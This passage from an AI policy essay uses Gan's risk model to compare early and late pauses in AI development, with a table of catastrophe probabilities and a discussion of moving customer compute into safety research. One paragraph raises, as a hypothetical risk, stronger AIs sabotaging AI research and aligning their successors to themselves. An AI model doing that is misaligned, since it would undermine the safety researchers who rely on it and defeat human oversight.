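Gan's model can be used to compare early and late pauses. It assumes that stronger models make safety research more productive and that knowledge gained from weak models partly stops applying to strong ones. Both assumptions favour a later pause. In the table, a company pauses for 12 months, moves its capability compute into safety research and then follows its original schedule a year late. Without the pause, the modelled probability of catastrophe is 75%.

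| Productivity of safety research at TED-AI | Early knowledge that still applies at TED-AI | Best month to begin | Risk if the pause begins at month 0 | Risk if it begins in the best month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as at the start | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| 3 times as high | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Same as at the start | Half | 2.1 | 31% | 31% |
| 3 times as high | Half | 9.2 | 30% | 27% |

Waiting is noticeably better only if both assumptions hold, and then by just three points. The starting date matters much less than whether early knowledge carries over to later models, which shifts the remaining risk between about 15% and about 30%.

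Higher research productivity matters more for a pause of a few weeks than for a year-long one, because a year of safety research removes most of the later danger whenever it happens. Gan's paper covers only the year-long case, but applying its formula to a pause of a few weeks gives a best date of about month 12 if productivity triples by TED-AI and all knowledge carries over. Each week is then worth about 10% more than at the start. If productivity rises tenfold, the best date is about month 15, and each week is worth almost 50% more. Someone who expects a windfall as large as Bostrom's, and can pause for only a few weeks, therefore has a good reason to wait.

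But waiting works only if the company or government stops in time. In Gan's basic scenario, a pause does more harm than good from about month 16, so a pause planned for month 9 but started seven months late would come too late to help. The AI Futures Project worries that a government might change its mind before the Automated Coder arrives, or that companies may have passed even more dangerous milestones by the time everybody agrees it has arrived. Pausing earlier also gives officials practice and sets a precedent.

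MichaelDickens likewise thinks that stopping will be harder once AI reaches human level than it is now (*Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP*, 2026). But Bostrom mentions that people may find an early pause pointless and be less willing to pause again when it would help.

Stronger models may also be less trustworthy assistants. The AI Futures Project says that one advantage of a long waiting period is delaying the point at which AIs could sabotage AI research and align the next model to themselves. If safety researchers relied on such models during a late pause, they might learn much less than they think, and the productivity that justified pausing late would partly disappear.

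Starting early seems safer for a year-long pause. In Gan's scenarios, an early start raises the risk by at most three points compared with the best date, whereas waiting too long can make the pause useless or harmful. The best time for a pause of a few weeks depends mostly on how much trustworthy help stronger models will give, which nobody knows yet. As an earlier section showed, a country whose rivals keep training may not be able to risk a long pause, whether early or late.

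### More safety research without a delay

A company can also expand safety research without slowing capability research, by using chips that would otherwise serve its customers. Because this doesn't delay capability research, it adds no exposure and creates no overhang. If the safety research fails, the risk of catastrophe is unchanged.

Gan calculates the effect of this if customers gave up 11.5% of the services they would have received during the climb, or about two months' worth. Putting the most resources into safety early on, when knowledge can protect more of the climb, cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if it starts lower. Policies that also take compute from capability research reduce the probability by less than one additional percentage point for the same loss of services.

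By the same equations, a complete halt at the start of the climb would need to last about three and a half months to get from 75% to 51%, even if the company moved all its capability compute into safety research. A six-week halt of that kind, which would go much further than Anthropic's delay, would reduce the risk only to about 66%. (Neither figure is in Gan's paper.)

The comparison favours taking compute from customers partly because the model assumes that safety research is productive and can use many more chips. It also assumes that a company can give customers the chips from capability research once that research is finished, so customers lose a lot from any delay. If the company could not do this, or if capability research already took more than 64% of its compute, taking chips from capability research would reduce risk with less loss to customers. Gan notes that at least 73% of one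 frontier company's compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers, according to its 2026 accounts. For a company like that, slowing capability research may harm customers less than taking their chips.
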